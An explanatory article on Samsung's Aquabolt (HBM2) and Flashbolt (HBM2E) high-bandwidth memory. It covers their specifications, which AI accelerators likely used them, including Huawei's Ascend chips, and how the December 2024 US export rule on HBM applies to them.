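# Samsung's Aquabolt and Flashbolt memory: specifications, customers and the Chinese stockpile of 2024

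## Aquabolt, Samsung's HBM2 memory of 2018

Aquabolt and Flashbolt are two generations of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from the South Korean company Samsung Electronics, used in AI accelerators (processors built for AI or scientific computing), supercomputers and high-end graphics cards. HBM is DRAM, like the working memory in a laptop, but its chips sit in a vertical stack right beside the processor instead of spread across a circuit board. Samsung began mass-producing Aquabolt in January 2018. Flashbolt, with twice the capacity per stack, followed in 2020. Both were old products by December 2024, when the United States restricted HBM sales to China. News outlets reported that Chinese firms had bought large numbers of Samsung's older stacks before the restrictions.

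### How a stack feeds a processor

An accelerator does arithmetic much faster than memory can supply it with numbers. The A100, which the US chip designer Nvidia launched in 2020, peaks at 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, while its memory delivers 1,555 gigabytes a second (GB/s) (Nvidia, 2020). That is about 200 operations per byte, and a program that does fewer with each byte it fetches leaves part of the chip idle. A language model generating text for a single user does only about one, because the chip has to read more or less the whole model from memory for each new word and uses each two-byte number for just one multiplication and one addition.

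Engineers draw this trade-off as a "roofline" graph, which has a slope where memory bandwidth limits speed and a flat top where arithmetic does. In *Pivotal Memory Technologies Enabling New Generation of AI Workloads*, a Samsung slide deck from 2019, Shiah used Google's roofline graph for its TPU accelerator to argue that many deep-learning programs are on the slope, limited by memory bandwidth. Although the graph came from Google, Samsung had a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells memory.

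HBM gets more bandwidth mainly by adding connections rather than by running each one faster. A stack consists of a base die (a die is a single piece of silicon carrying a circuit) with four or eight memory dies on top, and is about 0.7 millimetres tall. Vertical electrical connections called through-silicon vias, or TSVs, pass through each die, and tiny solder bumps join them to the die above. The stack sits next to the processor on an interposer, a slab of silicon with much finer wiring than a circuit board allows. This wiring makes room for 1,024 data connections per stack, divided into eight channels of 128.

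Samsung sells finished stacks, which the customer combines with a processor and an interposer in one package. A chip designer can therefore, in principle, buy and store stacks before it has processors to go with them.

The bandwidth of a stack follows from its pin rate, the number of gigabits per second (Gbps) that one data connection carries:

**bandwidth in GB/s = pin rate in Gbps × 1,024 ÷ 8**

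Aquabolt's pin rate is 2.4 Gbps, and each stack has 1,024 data pins. Dividing by eight to convert bits to bytes, one stack moves 2.4 × 1,024 ÷ 8 = 307.2 GB/s. Four stacks around one processor move 1,228.8 GB/s, or about 1.2 terabytes a second (TB/s).

When it announced Aquabolt, Samsung (2018) compared a stack's bandwidth with that of one chip of GDDR5, the usual graphics-card memory of the time. A GDDR5 chip runs each connection at 8 Gbps, more than three times Aquabolt's rate, but has only 32 connections, which gives 32 GB/s. Samsung's headline figure was therefore that Aquabolt is 9.6 times faster. The comparison is slightly generous because an Aquabolt stack contains eight memory chips. Each of these delivers 38.4 GB/s, only 20% more than a GDDR5 chip. The bigger gain is in how much bandwidth fits around a processor. In Shiah's example, twelve GDDR5 chips provide 12 GB of memory and 384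 GB/s, whereas four Aquabolt stacks provide 32 GB and more than three times the bandwidth.

### What Samsung changed

Aquabolt was Samsung's second 8 GB stack built to HBM2, the second generation of the HBM standard. Its predecessor, Flarebolt, ran at 1.6 Gbps at 1.2 volts or 2.0 Gbps at 1.35 volts, which works out to 204.8 or 256 GB/s per stack. Aquabolt reached 2.4 Gbps at 1.2 volts. Samsung advertised an improvement of nearly 50%, which is correct for the slower Flarebolt, but the gain over the faster version is 20%.

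The voltage may matter as much as the speed. The energy a circuit uses to switch rises roughly with the square of the voltage, so a signal at 1.35 volts uses about a quarter more energy than one at 1.2. Shilov (2018) pointed out in *Samsung Starts Production of HBM2 “Aquabolt” Memory* that the HBM2 specification from the standards body JEDEC did not allow 1.35 volts and covered speeds only up to 2.0 Gbps. Aquabolt returned to the permitted 1.2 volts but exceeded the specification's top speed. JEDEC raised its official ceiling to 307 GB/s per stack in late 2018, which made 2.4 Gbps a standard speed that any manufacturer could aim for.

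The basic layout hardly changed. Each stack has eight memory dies of 8 gigabits, for a total of 64 gigabits (8 GB), and Shilov lists the same 20-nanometre manufacturing process for both generations. Samsung attributed the improvement to new TSV design and better heat control.

Each die has more than 5,000 TSVs, and with that many it is hard to make signals arrive at the same time. The differences in arrival time are known as clock skew. Each bit lasts 0.63 nanoseconds at 1.6 Gbps but only 0.42 at 2.4 Gbps, so the same skew takes up a larger share of the time available to read it. Samsung reported cutting the skew to "a very modest level". Shilov added that the company had reduced the differences in transfer speed between TSVs, but did not explain how.

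Samsung also added more thermal bumps, small contacts between the dies that help spread heat through the stack and out of it. Dies in the middle have no other easy way to cool. An additional protective layer at the bottom makes the package physically stronger. Samsung gave no figures for skew, temperature or power consumption, so outsiders could check the speed, voltage and capacity but not its other claims.

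### Which accelerators used it

Samsung did not name any buyers when it launched Aquabolt; it promised supply to "global IT customers". One page of Shiah's slides lists products that contain HBM, including Nvidia's P100 and V100, several AMD graphics cards, and Google's second TPU. Shiah presents these as examples of where HBM is used, not as a list of customers, and credits the technology press for the information.

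Accelerator makers do publish total memory bandwidth, so the formula can be reversed to find the pin rate. The pin rate equals the total bandwidth divided by the number of stacks, multiplied by 8 and divided by 1,024. If a maker gives the width of the memory interface instead of the number of stacks, each 1,024 bits of width means one stack.

| Accelerator | Published bandwidth (GB/s) | Active stacks | GB/s per stack | Pin rate (Gbps) |
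|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia P100 | 720 | 4 | 180 | 1.41 |
| Nvidia V100 | 900 | 4 | 225 | 1.76 |
| Nvidia V100S | 1,134 | 4 | 284 | 2.21 |
| Nvidia A100, 40 GB | 1,555 | 5 | 311 | 2.43 |
| AMD MI100 | 1,230 | 4 | 307 | 2.40 |
| Baidu Kunlun | 512 | 2 | 256 | 2.00 |
| Huawei Ascend 910 (2019) | 1,228 | 4 | 307 | 2.40 |

This calculation gives only a minimum speed grade, because the pin rate is the speed at which the accelerator runs its memory, which can be lower than the speed the memory can reach. For example, Samsung supplied the P100's stacks, according to a teardown by Yole Group, a market research firm that takes chips apart to estimate what they cost. AnandTech's *Samsung Increases Production Volumes of 8 GB HBM2 Chips* gives their rating as 2 Gbps, but Nvidia ran them at 1.4 Gbps.

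An accelerator whose HBM2 runs at 2.4 Gbps per pin could contain memory from either Samsung or SK hynix, its main competitor in HBM. When Aquabolt launched, Shilov noted that SK hynix already had 2.4 Gbps HBM2 in its catalogue for the first quarter of 2018. Identifying the manufacturer requires opening the package and examining the die, or disclosure by one of the companies.

#### The A100, where there is direct evidence

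Of the accelerators in the table, the 40 GB A100 has by far the best evidence for Aquabolt, but its pin rate is also the easiest to miscalculate. Photographs show six stacks around the processor, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Unveils Its Next-Generation 7nm Ampere A100 GPU for Data Centers* observed that six does not fit with 40 GB, because HBM2 stacks of this kind hold 8 GB each. Nvidia gave a vague answer when asked about it. Dividing the bandwidth among six stacks gives a pin rate of 2.0 Gbps, which would wrongly point to the older Flarebolt.

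Nvidia's technical description lists five active stacks of eight memory dies each, and a memory clock of 1,215 MHz with two transfers per cycle. That works out to 2.43 Gbps, about 1% above Aquabolt's advertised speed.

Two teardowns identify Samsung as the maker of the HBM2 in Nvidia's A100 GPU. TechInsights' *Samsung K4C8E1K6MX 2nd Gen. 8 Gb HBM2 DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis* analyses a memory die that the firm removed from an A100. Yole Group's *NVIDIA A100 Ampere GPU* lists 40 GB of Samsung HBM2, in stacks of eight memory dies and one logic die.

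Neither firm uses the name Aquabolt in its public summary. The identification rests on the wording "2nd Gen. 8 Gb HBM2", which closely matches Samsung's own description of Aquabolt as its second-generation 8 GB HBM2, and on a speed at which Flarebolt was never sold. This seems to be about the best evidence available without a statement from Samsung or Nvidia. The teardowns can't show whether Samsung was the only supplier, because they describe only the units that the two firms opened, and Nvidia may have bought from SK hynix as well.

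#### Fast enough, but with no known supplier

Nvidia's data sheet (2019) lists a memory bandwidth of 1,134 GB/s for the V100S, an upgraded V100, compared with 900 GB/s for the ordinary V100. If the V100S has four stacks, as the V100 does, its memory runs at 2.21 Gbps, which is above the fastest Flarebolt and below Aquabolt's limit. It is probably a 2.4 Gbps part running below its rated speed. The data sheet does not name the manufacturer, and the figures do not show whether it was Samsung or SK hynix.

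The memory speed of AMD's MI100 hardly needs calculating, because AMD's white paper on the chip's design gives it as 2.4 billion transfers a second per connection. AMD's product page lists a 4,096-bit interface and a 1.2 GHz memory clock, which are consistent with that speed. AMD does not name the memory supplier either.

AMD's use of Samsung memory in 2017 is weak evidence about whose memory it bought for the later MI100. That year the teardown firm System Plus Consulting opened AMD's Vega graphics processor and identified Samsung as the key memory supplier. The firm was surprised, because AMD's earlier HBM had come from SK hynix. But 3D InCites' *8GB HBM2 from Samsung becomes a standard for innovative graphic cards* (2017), which reported the finding, added that Samsung's was then the only 8 GB HBM2 stack on the market. By the time of the MI100, Samsung had competition.

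The same gap exists for the first Ascend 910, the AI accelerator that the Chinese company Huawei released in 2019. TechInsights describes it as having 32 GB of HBM2 and 1,228 GB/s of bandwidth. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, divided that bandwidth across four stacks and matched the result, 307 GB/s each, to the updated HBM2 standard of late 2018, but did not match it to a company. Samsung published the same total for four Aquabolt stacks, allowing for rounding, but four SK hynix stacks at the same pin rate would also provide it.

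ServeTheHome, reporting on Huawei's presentation of the Ascend 910, listed the package's contents as the main processor die, a separate die for input and output, four memory stacks, and two blank dies used only for mechanical stability. TechInsights later took the processor from a Huawei Atlas 300T card and studied its circuit layout, but the public summary of its *Huawei Ascend 910 AI Processor Digital Floorplan Analysis* covers the processor's memory interfaces and not the memory itself. Samsung therefore remains only a plausible supplier of the memory in the first Ascend 910.

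The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the processor until 2020, when US export controls stopped it from producing chips for Huawei. The first generation includes a model called the "Ascend 910 B", with a space, which is easily confused with the "Ascend 910B", a different chip that appeared in 2022.

#### Too slow to need Aquabolt

The V100 came out in 2017, before Aquabolt existed, and an early Nvidia data sheet already lists its full memory bandwidth of 900 GB/s. The V100's memory runs at 1.76 Gbps per pin, which is within Flarebolt's range. AnandTech linked Samsung's first 4 GB HBM2 stacks to the V100's processor that same year, so the early cards used Samsung memory, but not Aquabolt.

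The memory in later V100s is harder to identify. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Bumps All Tesla V100 Models to 32GB, Effective Immediately* describes how Nvidia doubled the card's memory to 32 GB by moving to stacks of eight dies. The bandwidth stayed at 900 GB/s. The published figures are consistent with 8 GB Flarebolt stacks, Aquabolt running well below its limit, or another company's product.

The Chinese search company Baidu may have been a customer for Samsung's HBM2 through its AI accelerator, Kunlun. Samsung made the processor on its 14-nanometre process and mounted it with two HBM2 stacks on an interposer, using its I-Cube packaging method. AnandTech's *Samsung Kicks Off Mass Production of AI Chip for Baidu* reported that production would start early in 2020 and that the chip would perform up to 260 trillion operations a second at 150 watts, with 512 GB/s of memory bandwidth.

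Yet 512 GB/s over two stacks is exactly 2.0 Gbps per pin, the speed of the faster Flarebolt. The memory might still be Aquabolt, slowed down to save power, but there is no particular reason to think so. Samsung probably supplied the memory, since it assembled the package, but even this is an inference. In the joint announcement, reproduced in I-Connect007's *Baidu and Samsung Electronics Ready for Production of Leading-Edge AI Chip*, Samsung's Ryan Lee talked about a foundry service, meaning the manufacture of chips that another company has designed. The public summary of TechInsights' *Baidu Kunlun1-T AI Processor with Samsung I-Cube 2.5D Package Technology* credits Samsung with the packaging but does not name the memory's maker. Its phrase "second generation high bandwidth memory" means HBM2, not Samsung's second generation of HBM2, which is Aquabolt.

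### Aquabolt-XL, with processing inside the memory

In February 2021 Samsung introduced Aquabolt-XL, a variant that does some of the arithmetic inside the memory stack, so part of the data never has to travel to the processor. This is meant to reduce the time the processor sits idle waiting for data. The technique is called processing-in-memory (PIM), and Samsung also calls the product HBM-PIM.

To add processing to Aquabolt, Samsung kept the top four memory dies of an ordinary stack and replaced the bottom four with dies that contain processing units as well as memory, according to *Samsung Demos In-Memory Processing* (Wheeler, 2021). According to *AME-PIM* (2026), a paper that builds on the design, Samsung left the memory cells unchanged and placed the processing units at the edge of the cell arrays, where data comes out. Each unit serves two banks, which are sections of memory that can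 work independently of the others. It has a small controller, some local storage, and an arithmetic unit that applies one instruction to sixteen numbers at once.

A memory controller that follows the JEDEC standard can drive Aquabolt-XL without changes or a special connection, because the host processor sends only the normal read and write commands. When the stack is in PIM mode, these commands trigger a calculation that takes a fixed time.

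The benefit comes from banks working in parallel. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the bandwidth available to the processing units as about 4.92 TB/s, four times the 1.23 TB/s at the external connection. Both figures appear to be totals for four stacks, since one stack's external bandwidth is still 307 GB/s.

At the launch, Samsung promised twice the system performance and more than 70% less energy use. In August 2021 it reported almost 2.5 times the system performance and more than 60% less energy use from a test in an Alveo accelerator card made by the chip company Xilinx. These are Samsung's own measurements, and the gain depends heavily on the program, because moving arithmetic into the memory helps only where memory was the bottleneck.

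Later tests on language models support this. The survey cites an HBM2-PIM system, also on an Alveo card, that produced about 348 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second with a GPT model of 1.3 billion parameters, roughly 1.6 times as many as an A100. That result covers only the steps where the chip multiplies a large table of numbers by a single column, which takes about one operation per byte. The model is also tiny by current standards. When the work needs more arithmetic per byte, the small processing units become the bottleneck, and the survey names their limited computing power as the main weakness of this class of memory.

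## Flashbolt, Samsung's HBM2E memory of 2020

Flashbolt doubled the capacity of a stack to 16 GB and raised its bandwidth by a third. Samsung first showed it on 19 March 2019 at GTC, Nvidia's developer conference (Samsung, 2019), but gave no date for mass production. Shilov (2019), in *Samsung HBM2E 'Flashbolt' Memory for GPUs*, thought the venue fitting, since Nvidia was one of the biggest buyers of HBM2. Samsung launched Flashbolt commercially on 4 February 2020 and planned volume production for the first half of the year. It seems to have kept to that schedule, because by early July Smith (2020), in the AnandTech article *SK Hynix*, described Samsung as the first company to ship HBM2E.

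### What HBM2E added to the standard

"HBM2E" is an informal name. JEDEC's January 2020 revision of the HBM2 standard, JESD235C, kept the name HBM2, but Samsung and SK hynix had already announced products as HBM2E. Smith (2020), in *JEDEC Updates HBM2 Memory Standard To 3.2 Gbps*, expected people to use the two names interchangeably, and they do. For example, *SMC-AI* (2026), a paper on simulating atoms with AI accelerators, lists Nvidia's A800, the Chinese-market version of the A100, with 80 GB of "HBM2" at 2.0 TB/s. Only HBM2E provides that much capacity and speed on this card. Memory listed as "HBM2" may therefore be HBM2E.

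The revision added two pin rates, 2.8 and 3.2 Gbps, above the old limit of 2.4. This raised the maximum bandwidth of a stack from 307 to 410 GB/s. The voltage stayed at 1.2 volts.

The new revision of the standard did not change the maximum capacity. The previous revision, from late 2018, already allowed 16-gigabit dies and stacks of up to twelve, for a maximum of 24 GB, according to the announcement carried by Design & Reuse. Flashbolt's 16 GB was therefore within the earlier limit, and only its speed required new rules.

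### The design of the stack

Flashbolt stacks eight 16-gigabit memory dies on a base die, which Samsung (2020) calls a buffer chip. Samsung makes the memory dies on its "1y" process, the second of its 10-nanometre-class generations. This process is finer than Aquabolt's and fits more memory cells on a die, so Samsung could double the capacity without stacking more dies.

Each die has more than 5,600 TSVs, and more than 40,000 microbumps connect the package. These figures are consistent, since eight dies with 5,600 connections each make 44,800. Flashbolt has the same number of data connections as Aquabolt, so its extra bandwidth comes from running each one faster. Samsung attributes the higher speed to a proprietary circuit design for signal transmission, which it does not describe further.

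| | Aquabolt | Flashbolt |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | January 2018 | February 2020 |
| Memory dies | 8 × 8 gigabits | 8 × 16 gigabits |
| Capacity per stack | 8 GB | 16 GB |
| Manufacturing process | 20 nm | 1y (10 nm class) |
| TSVs per die | over 5,000 | over 5,600 |
| Rated pin rate | 2.4 Gbps | 3.2 Gbps |
| Bandwidth per stack | 307 GB/s | 410 GB/s |
| Voltage | 1.2 V | probably 1.2 V |

Flashbolt probably runs at 1.2 volts. Samsung's launch announcement left out the voltage, and Smith put a question mark beside that figure in a comparison table. Samsung also promised a sharp improvement in power efficiency but gave no number.

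Capacity grew faster than bandwidth, so reading a full stack takes longer, 39 milliseconds for Flashbolt compared with 26 for Aquabolt. A language model that fills the memory can therefore generate at most about 26 words a second, down from about 38. However, the model can be twice as large, or the same model can run on half as many accelerators.

Flashbolt's rated speed of 3.2 Gbps gives it 1.33 times Aquabolt's bandwidth. In its launch announcement, Samsung also reported 4.2 Gbps as the highest rate it had tested, which it said might be useful in "certain future applications". The bandwidth at that rate would be 538 GB/s, or 1.75 times Aquabolt's. Smith pointed out that 4.2 Gbps was outside the standard, that no existing memory controller was known to keep up with it, and that its effect on power consumption was unknown.

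Samsung may have sold a somewhat faster version later. The parts distributor Fusion Worldwide's *KHAA84901B-JC17* page lists a 16 GB Samsung HBM2E stack with a voltage of 1.2 volts and a speed of 3.6 gigahertz, presumably meaning gigabits per second. A reseller's catalogue is weak evidence for a specification, and none of the accelerators discussed below runs its memory that fast.

### SK hynix's faster rival

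Samsung had the HBM2E market to itself only briefly. On 2 July 2020, SK hynix (2020) announced full-scale mass production of its own version, ten months after announcing its development. Like Flashbolt, the SK hynix stack has eight 16-gigabit dies, giving 16 GB, and 1,024 data connections. But SK hynix rated it at 3.6 Gbps per connection, or 460 GB/s in total, about an eighth more than Flashbolt.

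An accelerator with 16 GB stacks at 3.2 Gbps could contain memory from either Samsung or SK hynix, so the maker can't be identified from the speed, as with HBM2 at 2.4 Gbps. A higher speed would have been weak evidence for SK hynix, but most accelerators of this generation used 3.2 Gbps.

### Which accelerators use this grade of memory

The table applies the same calculation as for Aquabolt to accelerators with HBM2E. Some makers round their totals, so the bandwidth per stack is approximate.

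| Accelerator | Capacity | Active stacks | Published bandwidth | Per stack | Memory supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100, 80 GB | 80 GB | 5 | 2,039 GB/s | 408 GB/s | not disclosed |
| AMD MI210 | 64 GB | 4 | 1.6 TB/s | about 400 GB/s | not disclosed |
| AMD MI250 and MI250X | 128 GB | 8 | 3.2 TB/s | about 400 GB/s | not disclosed |
| Huawei Ascend 910B1, B2 and B3 | 64 GB | 4 | 1,600 GB/s | 400 GB/s | not identified |
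| Huawei Ascend 910B4 | 32 GB | 2 | 800 GB/s | 400 GB/s | not identified |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 128 GB | 8 | 3.2 TB/s | about 400 GB/s | Samsung and SK hynix, in different samples |

Nvidia announced the 80 GB A100 in November 2020, six months after the 40 GB model. It has the same processor and number of active stacks. Nvidia's data sheet lists a bandwidth of 2,039 GB/s, 31% more than the 40 GB model's, which works out to 3.19 Gbps per pin. Peak arithmetic throughput did not change, so a program needs about 150 operations per byte transferred to reach it, down from 200.

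The timing of this upgrade probably reflects when the memory became available. *NVIDIA Announces A100 80GB* (Smith, 2020) notes that Samsung and SK hynix had both begun mass-producing HBM2E only earlier that year. Nvidia did not say which of them it bought from. The teardowns that found Samsung memory in an A100 were of the 40 GB model, so they can't show who supplied the 80 GB model, which uses different stacks and had a second qualified manufacturer available.

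AMD also doesn't name the memory suppliers for its MI200 series, whose top model came out in November 2021, but it does specify the configuration. AMD's product page lists the MI250X with 128 GB of HBM2E, an 8,192-bit interface and a memory clock of 1.6 GHz. With two transfers per clock cycle, that is 3.2 Gbps per pin. Slides that AMD (2022) presented at the Hot Chips conference confirm eight stacks. The MI250 and MI250X each contain two processor dies, and the MI210 has one. According to AMD's white paper, the MI210 has half the memory and bandwidth at the same clock speed.

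The firmest public identification of Samsung's HBM2E outside China is in Intel's Xeon CPU Max 9462, a server processor (not an accelerator) with HBM in its package. TechInsights' *Samsung K4C6E1K6MB 3rd Gen. 16Gb HBM2E DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis* describes a die that the firm found on that processor. The public summary doesn't use the name Flashbolt, but "3rd Gen." and 16 gigabits match Samsung's description of Flashbolt.

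### The memory of the Ascend 910B and 910C

The number of Huawei Ascend chips that a supply of memory could equip depends on how many stacks each chip uses. CSET worked out the memory configuration of the 910B, the successor to the first Ascend 910, from technical documents. It found that the 910B1, 910B2 and 910B3 each appear to have four 16 GB stacks, for a total of 64 GB and a bandwidth of 1,600 GB/s. The 910B4 appears to have only two stacks, with half the capacity and half the bandwidth.

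CSET words its count cautiously and bases it partly on dividing the total bandwidth by the maximum bandwidth of one stack. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm relaying an article by Tom's Hardware, also reports four HBM stacks in a 910B, each about 85 square millimetres. This is weak confirmation, since the article may rely on the same documents as CSET.

Better evidence comes from the 910C, which joins two 910B processor dies in one package. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a paper on Huawei's 384-accelerator computing system, describes two identical dies that share eight memory stacks, or four per die. It also lists 24 matrix cores and 48 vector cores on each die. These counts match the later version of the 910B1 in CSET's analysis, which has 24 cores, each with one matrix unit and two vector units.

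The paper calls the chip "Ascend 910", the name of the 2019 product. But *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) identifies the same system's accelerator as the 910C and also describes two dies. CSET had earlier concluded from changes in Huawei's documentation that the company had cut the 910C back to the specifications of a 910B, but the later papers show that the chip in use is the two-die version.

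*AMLA* (2025), a paper on speeding up language models on this hardware, lists a capacity of 64 GB and a bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s per die, or 128 GB and 3.2 TB/s for the whole package. *SMC-AI* gives the same totals but takes its bandwidth figure from an earlier paper, so it isn't an independent check.

From these numbers it is possible to work out what kind of stack Huawei needed:

- **Capacity:** 128 GB across eight stacks is 16 GB each. Eight Aquabolt stacks would provide only 64 GB.
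- **Speed:** 3,200 GB/s across eight stacks is 400 GB/s each, or 3.125 Gbps per pin. HBM2E at 2.8 Gbps delivers 358 GB/s, which is too slow. At 3.2 Gbps it delivers 410 GB/s, about 2% more than necessary.

That 2% difference may just be rounding. AMD's MI250X also has eight stacks and 128 GB, and its memory runs at exactly 3.2 Gbps, for a total of 3,277 GB/s, which AMD advertises as 3.2 TB/s. Huawei may have rounded the same way.

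HBM3, the next generation, could also have met these requirements, but Huawei would have run it at about half its speed. CSET's documents also specify HBM2E for the 910B. Flashbolt therefore fits both chips almost exactly, as does SK hynix's stack.

Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights opened several of Huawei's 910C chips and found HBM2E from Samsung and SK hynix in different samples. The sample is too small to show what share of the 910C's memory Samsung supplied. No comparable teardown of the 910B's memory is public, so Samsung's role in that chip is inferred from the matching specifications and the shared processor design.

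Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950, instead uses HBM that Huawei developed itself, according to TrendForce's account of the company's 2025 roadmap.

### Samsung after the move to HBM3

By the time Huawei was building the 910C, HBM2E was two generations behind the newest memory. Nvidia had switched to HBM3 with the H100 in 2022. The H100's main version has 80 GB of memory, the same as the larger A100, but its bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s is 64% higher. SK hynix was Nvidia's first supplier of HBM3, and Samsung had trouble following.

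Before Nvidia buys a new type of stack in volume, it qualifies the memory by testing whether it works reliably with its processors. In May 2024 Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that Samsung's HBM3 and HBM3E had failed Nvidia's tests because of heat and power consumption. Samsung denied this and said that testing was going as planned. Two months later Reuters, again citing unnamed sources, reported that Nvidia had approved Samsung's HBM3, but so far only for the H20, a less powerful accelerator for the Chinese market. HBM3E took longer, and Korean newspapers did not report approval of the twelve-die version until September 2025.

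The delay hurt Samsung's sales. The research firm Counterpoint estimated Samsung's share of HBM revenue in the third quarter of 2025 at 22%, against 57% for SK hynix and 21% for the US company Micron, according to *The HBM4E sampling race obscures who actually holds Rubin*, a post on the investment blog Borecraft. Samsung has since done better with HBM4, which it is mass-producing. AMD has signed a memorandum of understanding with Samsung on primary supply of HBM4 for the MI455X accelerator.

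Samsung has probably ended HBM2E production or cut it to very little, but the date of the last Flashbolt stack is not public. In April 2025 Tsai and Li wrote in *Samsung reportedly exits HBM2E under Chinese price offensive* that the company was scaling the business back to concentrate on HBM3E and HBM4. SamMobile (2025), a news site about Samsung products, wrote that Samsung was "wrapping up" production because it expected cheap competition from Chinese memory makers. Both passed this on as a report, not as an announcement by Samsung. The US restrictions of December 2024 had also cut off much of the Chinese demand for separate stacks, which gave Samsung another reason to stop.

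## The US export rule of December 2024 and why it covered older memory

On 2 December 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales of separate HBM stacks to China as a whole for the first time. Its earlier rules, from October 2022 and October 2023, covered powerful AI processors and the machines for making them, but had little effect on memory. Chinese firms could therefore still buy HBM in large volumes and combine it with their own processors, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, an analysis from CSIS, a Washington research institute.

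The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that China's own AI chips depend on imported HBM, and that restricting the memory should slow the country's efforts to produce such chips. The rule had to cover older memory because Huawei's Ascend 910C uses HBM2E, and a control that began at HBM3 would not have restricted its supply. The bureau also restricted some of the equipment for etching TSVs, which would have helped Chinese manufacturers build HBM stacks themselves.

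### A limit on bandwidth per square millimetre

The rule covers HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" of more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre. This density is the bandwidth of a stack divided by its area, or by the area of the package if the stack comes in one. BIS states, "All HBM stacks currently in production exceed this threshold." The law firm Covington reads the rule the same way in *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). Memory above the limit counts as HBM even if it doesn't follow the JEDEC standard.

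BIS limited bandwidth density, meaning bandwidth per unit of area, because a limit on the bandwidth of each stack would be easy to avoid. A manufacturer could sell smaller, slower stacks, and the customer could fit more of them around a processor at little extra cost. Halving both the area and the bandwidth of a stack leaves its bandwidth density unchanged. The measure also excludes ordinary consumer DRAM, which has much less bandwidth for its size.

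Anyone sending controlled HBM to China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran, needs a licence. If the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of these places, BIS reviews the application with a presumption of denial, meaning it will normally refuse. For other buyers, such as a US company's factory in China, there is a presumption of approval. BIS also requires a licence for shipments to Chinese-owned companies abroad, so a Chinese company can't avoid the rule by ordering through a subsidiary in Vietnam.

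Samsung's sales to China need not involve anyone in the United States. The US government claims authority over such sales through "foreign direct product rules", which apply to certain goods that foreign factories make with US technology, software or equipment. BIS already had such a rule for advanced computing chips and added HBM to it. CSIS points out that Samsung and SK hynix use US equipment to make all their chips, so their HBM falls under the rule.

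### The density of Aquabolt and Flashbolt

The bandwidth of both Samsung memories is public, but the area of a stack is harder to establish. *US Curbs HBM Exports To China*, an article on the news site The Next Platform, assumes 100 to 125 square millimetres and calculates a bandwidth density of about 3.1 GB/s per square millimetre for HBM2 and 3.7 to 4.6 for HBM2E. The HBM2E figures use the 461 GB/s bandwidth of SK hynix's stack. Flashbolt is slower, so its density is lower for the same area.

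| Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Density at 100 mm² | Density at 125 mm² | Density is above 2 if the area is below | Density is above 3.3 if the area is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aquabolt | 307.2 | 3.07 | 2.46 | 154 mm² | 93 mm² |
| Flashbolt | 409.6 | 4.10 | 3.28 | 205 mm² | 124 mm² |
| SK hynix HBM2E | 460.8 | 4.61 | 3.69 | 230 mm² | 140 mm² |

The rule covers both Samsung memories at every stack area in the assumed range, because their bandwidth density stays above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. An Aquabolt stack would have to be larger than 154 square millimetres to fall outside the rule, and a Flashbolt stack larger than 205.

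A stack's area does matter for the higher limit of 3.3, which decides whether the stack can qualify for an exception. Flashbolt is probably above that limit. Stacks of the same grade in Huawei's 910B measure about 85 square millimetres, according to TrendForce, and at that size Flashbolt's density would be 4.8. Aquabolt is closer to the limit. Its density is below 3.3 if The Next Platform's assumed range of sizes is right, but would reach 3.3 if the stack were 7% smaller than the bottom of that range.

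### An exception for slower memory

The rule controlled HBM2E and even HBM2, because both exceed the threshold of 2. The common claim that it controlled only memory "more advanced than HBM2E" is therefore wrong. The mistake may come from confusing the threshold with the 3.3 limit, which belongs to a licence exception. CSIS itself gives 3.3 as the point where the country-wide controls begin, but it places HBM2E on the prohibited side, so the claim would be wrong even on that reading.

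US officials did tell CSIS that they meant to let HBM2 sales to China continue, with strict checks on who buys the memory and what for. The exception is how they did it. HBM2 is a controlled product that an exporter may ship without a licence if the sale meets every condition, and otherwise the exporter has to apply for one. The conditions are in BIS's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*:

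- **Seller:** The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or a close partner country, and no parent company in China or another embargoed country. South Korea is on the list of partners, so Samsung can qualify.
- **Buyer:** The company that designs the finished chip must buy the stacks directly. Sales to distributors are not eligible, and other middlemen may only handle freight or customs for the packaging site.
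- **Destination:** The stacks must go straight to the site that will package them with a processor. That site can't be a factory in China that also produces advanced chips.
- **Finished product:** The packaged chip must stay below the limits that BIS sets for AI processors, with a narrow exemption for some work at packaging sites owned by US or allied companies.

The checks after delivery depend on who owns the packaging site. A US or allied packaging company must confirm in writing that it packaged the stacks and sent them to the designer. Any other site, including a Chinese one, must return the finished chips to the exporter, which compares the number of stacks in them with the number shipped. If more than 1% are unaccounted for, the exporter must resolve the discrepancy before delivering the chips or shipping more memory to the same companies. If it can't, it has 60 days to report the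 discrepancy to BIS.

These conditions make it very hard to build a stockpile under the exception. A distributor can't buy the stacks to resell, and a chip designer can't store them while it waits for processors. The conditions also rule out the Ascend 910C, because its HBM2E is probably too dense and the finished accelerator is too powerful. A weaker chip could qualify, even one for AI, because the exception limits a chip's performance but not its purpose.

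BIS also created a temporary authorisation, set to run until 31 December 2026. Under certain conditions, it allows HBM into China for products, such as consumer electronics, that are not themselves restricted. Covington noticed that the original text refers to the wrong licence requirement, apparently a drafting error.

### Processors sold with their memory

The HBM control does not apply to a co-packaged chip (a processor and HBM in one package) if its main function is processing. BIS judges such a chip by its computing power instead. One limit is a "total processing performance" of 4,800. This score is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers used. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the limit. A chip with a lower score can also be restricted if it has a lot of computing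 power for its area.

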